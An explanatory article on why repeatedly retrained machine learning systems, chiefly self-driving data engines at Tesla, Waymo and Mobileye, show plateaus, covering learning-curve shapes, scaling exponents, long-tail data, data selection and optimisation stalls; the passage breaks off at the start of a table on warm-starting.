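# Why progress in repeatedly retrained machine learning systems plateaus, and what that does to forecasts

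## What does it mean for a repeatedly retrained system to plateau?

An iteratively trained system is a machine learning model that its developers improve in rounds. They release a version, collect data on how it performs, train a new version on the enlarged data set, and release that one. Self-driving software is the best-known example. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of how the industry assembles its data, describes this process at Tesla, Waymo, Aurora and Momenta. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI uses the same process.

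Repeatedly retrained systems often reach a plateau, a stretch in which further rounds of the same work bring little or no measured improvement. The idea comes from the psychology of skill, and Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, traces it to an 1899 study of telegraph operators. Their measured performance stopped improving for a time while they moved from handling single letters to words, and later phrases. A plateau of that kind ends by itself, but while it lasts it looks much the same as a ceiling, which is the level that a given method approaches and cannot pass until somebody changes the method.

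### One turn of a data engine

Tesla calls its version of the loop a data engine. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, described it in a talk transcribed as *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, using tunnels as one example. Engineers first train a neural network on a seed set of camera images, perhaps chosen at random, on which people have drawn the correct lane lines. They then deploy the network in customers' cars. Suppose it does well on open roads but often gets the lines wrong in tunnels.

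To find that out, the company needs a signal from the cars, such as a driver's intervention or a prediction in which the network has low confidence. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that Tesla's engineers noticed trouble with stop signs behind foliage partly through a less obvious signal, the flickering of the boxes that the software drew around the signs. By 2021 the fleet ran 221 hand-written triggers for spotting useful scenes, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. When a trigger fires, the car sends its images to the company. Engineers add the failed case to a set of unit tests, fixed checks that show whether later versions have solved the problem.

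Training on one bad image improves a network very little, so engineers need to find thousands like it. *System and method for obtaining training data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent held by Tesla, explains how. Engineers train a small trigger classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures, some with a tunnel exit and some without. The classifier takes its input from a late layer of the network already running in the car, so it needs little extra computing, and Tesla can send it to cars without changing the driving software. It scores how closely each passing scene resembles a tunnel exit, and the car uploads those above a threshold, in one version at most once every 30 minutes. A search of this sort for the half-hidden stop signs collected tens of thousands of images.

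People then draw the correct lines on the new images. Sometimes software can get the labels from the recording instead. To teach a network to predict that another car is about to cut in, Tesla collected roughly half a million images of cars changing lanes, and software labelled them by working backwards from the moment of the change.

The engineers retrain the model on the old and new images together. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi describes retraining its own model on each batch of corrections along with a sample of earlier records, which helps the model keep the abilities it already had.

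Before releasing a new network, Tesla runs the unit tests and also uses what it calls shadow mode, in which the network makes predictions in customers' cars but controls nothing. Tesla compares the predictions with what then happened, and the mistakes become training data. According to Dynamically Typed, the data set behind Tesla's 2021 camera-only system went through this loop seven times. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a slightly different process for its driverless taxis. A separate model called the Critic flags poor driving, and the company generates better behaviour for the same events as training data. The retrained driver is then tested in a simulator and undergoes a safety review before it is released. After release, the next round of retraining starts from the failures that remain.

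### The shapes of a learning curve

Recording a system's error after each round of retraining produces a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the term strictly as the expected error on unseen cases plotted against the number of training examples. Other people also use it for error plotted against the steps of a single training run or against computing power, and Novikov warns that calling a curve "exponential" is meaningless without saying what the horizontal axis measures. For a product, that axis is often calendar time, which combines the effects of training examples, training steps and computing power with those of the number of engineers and the length of the testing queue.

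The table gives invented numbers for four systems. Each fails at about 50 of every 100 awkward junctions after its first round, and each round adds the same amount of data.

| Rounds completed | Logarithmic | Power law | Exponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 48.1 |
| 4 | 34 | 32 | 25.6 | 45.2 |
| 8 | 26 | 25.6 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 16 | 18 | 20.5 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
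| 32 | 10 | 16.4 | under 0.1 | 10 |
| 64 | 2 | 13.1 | under 0.1 | 10 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds removes eight failures on the logarithmic curve and a fifth of the remaining failures on the power-law curve. The exponential curve loses a fifth in every round, so it soon falls below the other two. The S-shaped system hardly improves at first, then improves fast, then levels off at a ceiling of ten failures. Any of the other curves can also be given a ceiling by adding a constant to its formula.

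The logarithmic column cannot keep following its formula, which gives minus six failures at 128 rounds. Viering and Loog raise the same objection to a Google team's report that image-recognition performance grew with the logarithm of the amount of data. The performance score has a maximum, so a logarithmic fit must eventually stop holding.

Novikov derives the other three shapes from one equation. Let *L* be the probability that the next situation is one the system has already mastered, so 1 − *L* is what remains. If each round adds γ(1 − *L*), a fixed fraction of the remainder, the curve is exponential. If each round adds μ*L*(1 − *L*), the gain depends on both what the system has mastered and what remains, and the result is an S-curve. If each round adds η(1 − *L*)<sup>1+*a*</sup>, where *a* is positive, the result is a power law. When the remainder shrinks from 50% to 10%, the gain per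 round falls by a factor of five on the exponential curve, but by a factor of 625 on the power-law curve with *a* = 3, which is much like the one in the table.

This is why steady progress can feel like a stall. Suppose that a round takes a month and that a customer drives through ten awkward junctions a week. On the power-law curve, the car fails at five of them after the first month and at four after the second, which the customer may well notice. The sixteen months from round 16 to round 32 also remove a fifth of the failures, but that is a drop from about 2.1 a week to 1.6, and ordinary variation between weeks will hide it. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the whole history is a straight line. Developers looking at that chart see no slowdown, and they are right that error still falls at the same proportional rate each time the data doubles, but the customer is also right that the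 car improves less each month.

### Three things people call a local optimum

A local optimum is a state that no small change improves, although a better state exists further away. People discussing stalled systems use the term for three different situations, which need different remedies.

The narrowest use concerns the training algorithm. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. It can stop at a setting where every small step increases the error, even though a very different setting would do better. Engineers can respond within a single training run, for example by starting from a different setting. However, a flat training curve is weak evidence of such a trap. Novikov gives the formula for a case with no trap, where noise alone keeps the error above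 a floor proportional to the step size.

A whole data engine can also get stuck because it no longer collects the data it needs. In an example from Karpathy's talk, images requested at random from the fleet mostly show cars going forward on a highway, and a network trained on them may predict a straight lane where the road bends. Requesting more random images would mostly add more highway. Triggers are meant to collect other cases, but they catch only the failures that set them off. If the network is confidently wrong and the driver does nothing, the company receives no image, and the car can keep repeating the mistake even if each retrained network fits its data almost perfectly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of an automated driver "grading its own homework" when it has no strong independent critic. The company adds that human supervisors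 may smooth over novel situations without noticing, so the system never encounters them. That is plausible, but the argument also favors Waymo, whose cars drive without supervisors.

Lastly, people speak of a local optimum when a design has reached its ceiling. Statistics describes this case exactly by dividing the gap between a system's error and the lowest possible error into two parts. Estimation error comes from having seen too few examples, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Approximation error is the gap between the best system the design allows and the best possible system, and more data does not reduce it. If a system fails at 14 junctions in 100, the best version of its design would fail at 10, and the best possible system would fail at 1, then more data can remove at most four of the 13 avoidable failures. Waymo makes a claim of this type about the industry when it calls improving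 driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit", but it gives no measurements of where the ceiling is.

In an interview that Video Highlight's *Elon Musk* dates to 6 April 2022, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, why full self-driving had been so much harder to predict than car sales. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's TED Talk* quotes Musk as answering that there are "so many false dawns", when a team thinks it understands the problem and then hits a ceiling. In the transcript in Coconote's *Elon Musk's Optimistic Vision for Future Technologies*, Musk compares the progress to "a series of log curves". Each rises fairly straight, then flattens as returns diminish and ends in what Musk called a local maximum, after which the pattern repeats.

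This description is mathematically loose. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so a team on one would keep improving, though ever more slowly. A series of S-curves would fit better. The failure Musk describes seems closest to the exhausted design. His example was the early reliance on individual images, which leave ambiguities that a few seconds of video resolve. Single images could not have supplied the missing motion, however many were added. Musk showed no data, and blaming a deceptive problem suits someone whose forecasts have failed. But his account does explain how an informed insider could be wrong repeatedly, since early progress on each curve looks as if it will lead to a solution. When Anderson asked whether progress with Tesla's current design would tail off too, Musk replied that the company would solve the problem that year.

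### Slower progress, no progress and regression

People use "plateau" for systems that are still improving slowly, for systems that have stopped improving, and sometimes for systems that have got worse. These are hard to tell apart because tests are finite. If a car's true failure rate falls from 2% of scenes to 1.6% in the next version, it has dropped by a fifth. On a test of 200 scenes, that means about three failures instead of four, while chance alone moves the count by about two either way. Developers who draw fresh scenes for each version need about 9,000 per version for the difference to reach two standard errors. The same noise can make a system appear to decline when it hasn't. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) notes that measured curves are especially prone to false dips when developers run few tests or the curve has already flattened.

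The scoring rule can also create a plateau. Suppose a car's error in judging its position in the lane falls steadily from 60 centimetres to 20, and the test counts only errors under 25 as passes. The pass rate may stay near zero for most of that time and then jump. Novikov shows that pass-or-fail scoring can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one in this way, with no change in how the system learns.

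Regression means that a new version does worse at something the old one could do. One cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones. Replaying old data and running unit tests before release both guard against it. More data can do harm even without forgetting. Viering and Loog collect cases of "ill-behaved" learners whose expected error rises as the training set grows, although most measured curves do not behave this way.

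A single round of retraining often improves a system on some measures and worsens it on others. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) ran one round of an open-source loop on street cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to improve a detector of pedestrians and cyclists. They labelled 100 new frames and retrained. One saved version had the best mean average precision, a summary of detection quality across many confidence thresholds. It raised that measure by 17.45% but lowered recall, the share of real pedestrians and cyclists that the detector finds, by 2.45%. Another version, trained on the same data, raised recall by 26.05% but lowered precision, the share of detections that are correct, by 39.16%. The team selected each version using the same images on which it reported the scores, which inflates the measure used for selection, and a recall change as small as 2.45% may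 be noise. Still, whether the detector improved depends on whether missed cyclists matter more than false alarms. Similarly, an overall score can stay the same from one release to the next while performance improves in tunnels and worsens at roundabouts.

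## Why does each further gain need so much more data?

The measured error of large neural networks often follows a power law over a wide range. The usual formula also allows for a floor:

error = *E* + *A* · *n*<sup>−*a*</sup>

*n* is the number of training examples. *E* is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. *A* sets the size of the part of the error that more data can remove, and the scaling exponent *a* sets how fast that part shrinks as *n* grows. This *a* is the reciprocal of the *a* in Novikov's equation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same formula for loss, with *n* standing for data, model size or computing power. It treats the formula as a local description because the slope can change between experimental ranges.

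To cut the part above the floor to a tenth, developers need 10<sup>1/*a*</sup> times as much data. Halving the exponent *a* squares that multiple, so it rises from 100 when *a* is 0.5 to 10,000 when *a* is 0.25. When *a* is 0.1, it is ten billion.

Suppose a car fails at 10% of awkward junctions after training on a million clips, the floor is 2%, and *a* is 0.5. The failure rate would fall to 2.8% with 100 million clips and 2.08% with ten billion, but never below 2%. Real exponents are often smaller than 0.5. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) estimated that going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times the data, which implies an exponent of about 0.18 if there is no floor.

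### How rare cases produce a power law

These exponents are smaller than textbook statistics predicts. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that a model with a fixed number of parameters normally has an exponent of 0.5 or 1, depending on how its mistakes are scored. Hutter attributes the smaller values to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. On the road, these include a crowd spilling out of a bus or an aeroplane standing in the carriageway.

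Hutter's model is a very simple learner that memorises every situation it sees, gets that situation right from then on, and fails on anything new. If a situation makes up one scene in 1,000, the chance that the learner has not yet seen it is 37% after 1,000 scenes and about 0.005% after 10,000. The expected error on any one situation therefore falls exponentially. But by the time the learner has seen the one-in-1,000 situations, most of its remaining mistakes come from situations that are ten or a hundred times rarer, which take ten or a hundred times as many scenes to encounter.

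The total error depends on how many rare situations there are. Under a Zipf distribution, the *i*-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−*b*</sup>, with *b* greater than 1, and a smaller *b* means a heavier tail. Adding up the exponentials gives a power law with exponent (*b* − 1)/*b*, which is 0.5 for *b* = 2 and 0.2 for *b* = 1.25. Wrong or ambiguous labels add a floor and an extra term, but Hutter finds that they don't change the tail's exponent.

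If the list of situations is finite, the error eventually stops following the power law and falls exponentially again, at a rate set by the rarest situation. Hutter saw this in a learning curve built from the words of a single book. Nobody knows whether the list of driving situations is finite or, if it is, how long it is.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, mainly because a memoriser cannot generalise from one situation to a similar one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise questions how well simple models of this family represent language. Different kinds of data can also produce differently shaped curves. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies data generated by a layered grammar, in which symbols expand into groups of lower-level symbols. A model trained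 on such data can infer a rule only once it has enough examples to tell a real correlation from chance, so its learning curve can be S-shaped. The long tail is a good reason to expect a power law in driving, but it does not guarantee one.

### A derivation from Mobileye

In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argued in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that neural networks handle the tail even worse than a memoriser would. They attribute this to the combination of rare situations with ordinary ones that have several correct answers. For instance, a driver may safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the recording shows only one choice.

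The experiment uses a small network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on one example at a time. Nine in ten examples are variations of one common scene, each labeled with one of two equally correct answers, chosen by coin flip. The rest are rare scenes, each with one fixed answer, and their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

A rare scene that makes up a fraction *p* of the examples appears about *pT* times in *T* training steps. Each appearance pushes the network in the same direction, so the signal grows to about *pT*.

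Meanwhile, the common scene keeps disturbing the network. Even if the network has correctly learned that both answers are equally good, each new example shows only one of them and pushes the network towards it. These pushes average to zero, but their sum grows like a random walk, as √*T*. The examples have *d* dimensions, and a random push has only about 1/√*d* of its length in the one direction that matters for the rare scene. The accumulated noise in that direction is therefore about √(*T*/*d*).

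Dividing signal by noise gives *p*√(*Td*). The network can learn the scene reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, so *T* must be at least of order 1/(*d p*<sup>2</sup>). With *d* = 100, a scene that makes up one example in 10,000 takes about a million steps, in which it appears 100 times. A scene ten times rarer takes 100 million steps, because it appears a tenth as often and the network needs to see it 1,000 times.

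Suppose the network has learned the *i* most common of the rare scenes. The overall error, ε, is then the combined frequency of the rest, which is proportional to *i*<sup>1−*b*</sup>. The next scene to learn has a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−*b*</sup>, and therefore to ε<sup>*b*/(*b*−1)</sup>. Substituting this for *p* makes *T* proportional to 1/(*d* ε<sup>2*b*/(*b*−1)</sup>), so the error falls as *T*<sup>−(*b*−1)/(2*b*)</sup>.

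For *b* = 2, the next scene's frequency is proportional to ε<sup>2</sup> and the number of steps to ε<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent is therefore 0.25, and a tenfold cut in error takes 10,000 times the data. For *b* = 1.25, the frequency is proportional to ε<sup>5</sup> and the number of steps to ε<sup>−10</sup>, so the exponent is 0.1 and a tenfold cut takes ten billion times the data. Both exponents are half of Hutter's because the memoriser needs a scene to appear only about once, which takes about 1/*p* examples, whereas this network needs a number of examples that grows as 1/*p*<sup>2</sup>.

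That comparison also shows that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua overreach when they conclude that ambiguity and heavy tails create "fundamental information-theoretic limits". The rare scenes in their construction have fixed answers, so seeing each one once gives a learner all the information it needs. The training method is what requires the extra data, and a different method could in principle avoid needing it.

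This network might not need the full amount of extra data either. In the solution that the two researchers construct, the hidden units that handle rare scenes switch off when the common scene appears, and a unit of this type receives no update while it is off. If training got close to that solution, the noise would stop reaching those units. The derivation assumes that the noise keeps accumulating and does not address when it would stop.

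The values of *b* are illustrative too. The post compares *b* = 2 to natural language, but Hutter puts *b* for word frequencies near 1. At that value, both formulas give an exponent near zero, which means far slower improvement than anyone measures for language models. Single words are therefore probably the wrong unit for the tail of language. The right unit for driving is no clearer, and the post measures no tail for driving scenes. The post conjectures that deeper networks would do even worse because noise compounds through the layers, but it offers no experiment. Depth might equally help, if it lets a network treat a rare scene as a variant of a familiar one.

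Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The post criticizes end-to-end driving, in which one network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions by imitating people, and Mobileye sells an alternative to relying on that alone. The signal-to-noise argument is still a plausible explanation of why rare cases are harder to learn than their frequency suggests, but the exponent of 0.1 comes from a chosen *b* in an invented network.

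### Which exponent did language models show?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their small exponent with evidence from language models. They write that under the "Chinchilla law", error falls as data grows with an exponent below 0.1, and calculate that cutting the error from 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> would take 10<sup>20</sup> times the data.

Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind built to test its own scaling formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their loss as

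loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The data exponent is 0.28, almost three times what the Mobileye post reports. A later correction made it larger. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining a data exponent of 0.37 and a floor of 1.82. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, which the team confirmed.

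The figure below 0.1 matches an older OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reported exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for model size and 0.050 for computing power. Its formulas have no floor, which probably accounts for part of the difference. If a curve is approaching a floor, fitting a power law without one gives a tiny exponent. In the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, with the model-size term left out, total loss falls by only about 11% between ten billion and 100 billion tokens. A power law with no floor would need an exponent of about 0.05 to match that drop, although the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with an exponent of 0.37.

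| Source | Data exponent | What shrinks | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | Whole loss, no floor | About 34 billion times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | Data part of the loss, above a floor of 1.69 | About 3,700 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | Data part of the loss, above a floor of 1.82 | About 540 times |

All three exponents are for loss rather than failure rate. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%. If that floor is right, even a perfect model would score no better, because text is partly unpredictable. Driving is partly unpredictable too. A model that correctly gives two safe manoeuvres a probability of 50% each will always have a loss of 0.69 in that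 situation, but it need never crash.

The distinction between loss and error matters because the ε in Mobileye's derivation is an error, the share of cases not yet learned. In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state the empirical exponents for loss but present the 0.1 from their derivation as matching them. This compares error with loss, and the match depends on using the exponents from the formula without a floor.

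With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, a hundredfold cut in the part above the floor takes about 14 million times the data instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. That is still more than most companies could collect, so the general warning about diminishing returns still holds. But no language-model exponent can be used to calculate how much data the next improvement in a car will need. The Chinchilla formula is not very reliable even for language. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it fits the full original data set well, but predicts poorly when fitted to the smaller training runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times the computing power.

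*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent for language from two measurements of the text: how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text, and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The prediction has no adjustable parameters and agrees with the learning curves of the trained models. A small exponent in language can therefore also be explained without Mobileye's appeal to noise from ambiguous labels.

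### The march of nines

Karpathy described progress at Tesla differently in October 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reliability is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. Karpathy had taken a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought self-driving was nearly solved.

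Assuming that each nine takes the same amount of work is much more optimistic than assuming a power law. If each nine takes one unit of work, the error after *w* units is 10<sup>−*w*</sup>, so it declines exponentially. On a power law with a fixed method, each nine instead requires multiplying the total data by the same factor. The table starts every system at 90% with one unit of work or data, and assumes the error has no floor.

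| Reliability | Same work per nine | Power law, *a* = 0.5 | Power law, *a* = 0.25 | Power law, *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |

A floor makes the contrast sharper, since a method with a floor of 0.1% can never get past the third nine.

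Both descriptions can be true if "work" means something other than data. An engineering team's work may bring in far more data one year than the year before, because the fleet has grown or computers have become cheaper. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. With an exponent of 0.5, the useful data would have to grow a hundredfold for each nine, doubling every three to four and a half months. A young fleet's data might grow that fast for a while. With an exponent of 0.25, the data would have to double about every two months for five years, which is hard to believe.

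Changes of method can also keep the work per nine constant, even when each design follows a power law. A power law fixes the work needed for the next nine only while *E*, *A* and *a* stay the same, and Tesla changed its sensors, networks and labelling during those years. The work per nine stays constant if each new design removes nine-tenths of the remaining error for about the same effort. This resembles Musk's series of flattening curves, except that the flattened parts are short.

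The remaining possibility is that engineers choose which failures to fix. Karpathy spoke of "pockets of behavior that need patching", and a team that patches the most common failure first does not have to wait for random data to cover it. This can help because, in Hutter's model, the error on any one situation falls exponentially as examples of it arrive. But on a Zipf tail with *b* = 2, each further nine still requires patching ten times as many situations in total, and with *b* = 1.25 it requires 10,000 times as many. The number of patches per nine is constant only if the frequencies of situations fall exponentially with rank, or if later patches each fix a much larger family of situations than earlier ones did.

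We have little data for choosing among these explanations. Karpathy gave the number of nines from memory and said he wasn't sure of it, and two or three nines are too few to tell an exponential from a power law with rapidly growing effort. The march of nines is a useful warning that an impressive demonstration may be only the first of many equal steps, and Karpathy draws the same lesson for AI in general. Using it as a forecast assumes that data will keep growing or that better methods will keep arriving.

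### Choosing the data

The main argument against pessimism about power laws is that these laws describe data collected at random. If most new examples repeat what the system has already learned, developers should be able to improve it more with fewer, well-chosen examples.

Sorscher and colleagues worked this out for a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, which divides its inputs into two classes with a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random points, and a second, the student, learns from them. Points close to the teacher's boundary are harder to classify than those far from it, but they show more precisely where the boundary lies. The team ranked the points by difficulty, kept only the hardest, and calculated the error of a student trained on those.

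When the team kept a fixed fraction of the original pool, the error at first fell exponentially with the number of points kept, then returned to the same power law as random data. When they kept a smaller and smaller fraction as the pool grew, the error continued to fall at least exponentially. Each point added this way supplies a constant amount of new information, whereas each added random point supplies less than the last. When data are scarce, a student learns better from easy examples than from hard ones, because it has not yet learned roughly where the boundary is.

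The exponential improvement is in the number of examples kept, and the pool they come from has to grow much faster. The improvement also requires a nearly perfect ranking of the examples. In practice, a partly trained model has to do the ranking, and its decision boundary is slightly wrong. When that boundary was 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. Below those limits, the power law returned.

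In the team's experiments with real images, error fell faster than a power law for stretches on three standard data sets. A model that had already learned from a large image collection needed only 10% of a small data set to match training on all of it. On ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs, the team could discard about 20% without losing accuracy. That gain is modest, because on a power law with an exponent of 0.25, removing a fifth of the data at random would raise the removable error by only about 6%. The team notes that ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune, since its creators had already filtered out many uninformative pictures.

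A later paper, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), found that most methods that score examples and keep the highest-scoring ones do worse than random selection when they keep about 30% of the data or less, because the selected examples no longer resemble the full dataset. This is a serious objection to the promised exponential improvement, which depends on keeping ever smaller fractions of the data.

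Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derived conditions under which training on selected examples helps. In their simulations of a linear classifier, keeping only hard examples worked better than using everything when data were abundant and the source of the labels was accurate. When data were scarce or the labels came from a poor source, using more data worked better. They use this to explain conflicting results from language models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, a model trained on 1,000 selected solutions scored 56.7%, and one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%. The competition had 30 problems that year, so the two scores differ by one problem. This is good evidence that the other 58,000 solutions added little, but weak evidence that they did harm.

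On the hardest AIME questions, by contrast, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. The failure rate halved while the data grew a thousandfold, which would mean an exponent of about 0.1 if a single power law applied. The data sets came from different projects, and one with 10,000 examples beat one with 114,000, so data quality clearly mattered too. Still, a small selected set seems to have been enough for the average question but not for the hardest ones, and in driving the hard cases hold back the next nine of reliability.

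The most exact result so far relates error to the size of the whole pool, including the examples that are discarded. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, analysed a linear classifier trained with a common loss function. With random data the exponent is 0.5, so a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times the pool. Keeping only the hardest examples raises the exponent to 1, so the same cut takes ten times the pool. The best number to keep is twice the number of input dimensions, however large the pool, which meant 80 examples in simulations with 40 dimensions. The result assumes accurate labels and a perfect ranking of examples by difficulty. Even then, error follows a power law in the size of the pool, and no method could achieve an exponent above 1 in this setting.

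So selecting data reduces the work needed for each gain, but returns still diminish. The reduction may be large for a carmaker, because customers supply the driving and only the data the company keeps has to be labelled and used for training. Tesla's trigger classifiers select data this way, and Mobileye's derivation gives a reason to use them. The number of training steps required, *T*, is proportional to 1/*p*<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is a scene's share of the training data, so raising that share from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 cuts the required steps by a factor of 10,000.

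Mobileye's version is an AI agent called Meteor, described in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's companion post. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause in words, such as a detector that misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches an archive of driving video for similar scenes and generates artificial ones if there are too few. If the model does much worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the scenes on for training. This check guards against training on mislabelled or freak images, which can mislead methods that simply focus on the worst errors. The post shows examples of what Meteor finds but doesn't give failure rates from before and after its use.

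All these methods need some way to recognise useful examples, and they usually rank examples with a model that has gaps of its own. A perceptron with a tilted boundary therefore misranks examples, much as Tesla's triggers miss the mistakes its model makes confidently.

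## Why can retraining stall when data is plentiful?

A company can collect the examples its model needs and still see little improvement. Training may be stuck in a flat region of the loss surface, the model may learn poorly when it starts from the previous version's weights, or each release may break about as much as it fixes. The retraining loop may also never record some failures. Engineers can usually tell these causes apart with fairly simple tests.

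### Saddle points and flat regions

A network's error is like the height of a landscape that has one horizontal direction for each of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gradient descent moves downhill and slows where the ground is nearly level. Level ground may be the bottom of a valley, called a local minimum, or a saddle point, from which the error rises in some directions and falls in others. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that large networks mostly encounter saddle points, rather than the bad local minima that many researchers used to blame when networks got stuck.

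At a local minimum, the error curves upwards in every direction. If each direction had an independent, even chance of curving upwards, only about one in a million level points would be a minimum in a network with 20 weights. Real directions are not independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on results from physics about random error functions with many variables. In those functions, a level point with high error almost certainly has some downward directions, and the local minima have nearly the lowest error possible. The team then searched for level points in small networks trained on shrunken images of digits and objects, and found that points with higher error had a larger share of downward directions, as in the theory. This is decent evidence for small networks, but applying it to very large ones is an extrapolation.

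Gradient descent leaves a saddle slowly because each step is proportional to the curvature and to the network's distance from the saddle. With a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the step size) of 0.1 and a downward curvature of 0.01, that distance grows by 0.1% per step. Moving from a millionth of a unit away to one unit away takes about 13,800 steps, and halfway through them the network is still a thousandth of a unit away. The error looks flat for most of that time and then drops.

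Symmetry between a network's hidden units creates saddles of this kind. Two units with the same weights compute the same output and receive the same corrections, so they stay identical. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla derived how a student network with three hidden units learns from a teacher network with three. The student's units first settle into nearly the same blend of the teacher's three, and the error stays on a plateau. Tiny differences from the random start then grow until each student unit specialises in one teacher unit, and the error falls towards zero. When the learning rate is small, halving it doubles the length of the plateau.

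Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed how a network can get stuck at the performance of a smaller one. If one unit in the best network with two hidden units is split into two copies, the new three-unit network produces the same outputs however the copies divide the original output weight, so the points with equal error form a line. Under a certain condition on the data, part of that line consists of true local minima and the rest of saddles. Training on one example at a time moves the network along the line until it reaches a saddle and escapes. In a simulation that started close to such a minimum, the error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply. Fukumizu and Amari could meet the condition only with some data sets and starting points, so the simulation provides little evidence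 of how common these traps are.

Later work kept most of this account but corrected the claim that noise helps. In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, Straat and Biehl (2019) found similar behaviour in networks built from ReLU units, which are now widely used. According to *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, noise can also keep the kind of network that Fukumizu and Amari studied stuck in the flat region, making learning much slower than without noise.

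Test error can also plateau after training error has reached zero. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 117, using a fifth of the possible sums. It typically memorised these within 1,000 steps, but with a low learning rate it could keep getting the other sums wrong for hundreds of thousands of steps. Raising the learning rate then made test accuracy jump to 100%.

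Engineers can recognise a plateau of this kind by repeating the run with other learning rates and random starts. A larger learning rate shortens a plateau caused by a saddle, and a smaller one lowers an error floor caused by noise. They can also measure the curvature and look for directions in which the error still falls. Saddles seem unlikely to explain a stall that lasts through many releases, because developers run training many times with different settings, and each run would have to hit the same flat stretch.

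### Starting from the old model's weights

Reusing the previous model is a more plausible source of trouble for a data engine. When new data arrive, developers can train from random weights or continue from the old ones, which is called a warm start. A warm start seems to save computation, since most of the data have not changed.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested warm-starting on standard small-image datasets. They trained one network on half of the training images until it stopped improving, then on all of them. They trained a second network from random weights, using all the images from the beginning. The table shows the percentage of unseen images that each network classified correctly. ResNet is an 18-layer image network, SGD is gradient descent on small batches, and Adam is a variant that adjusts its own step sizes.

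| Model and training algorithm | Images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
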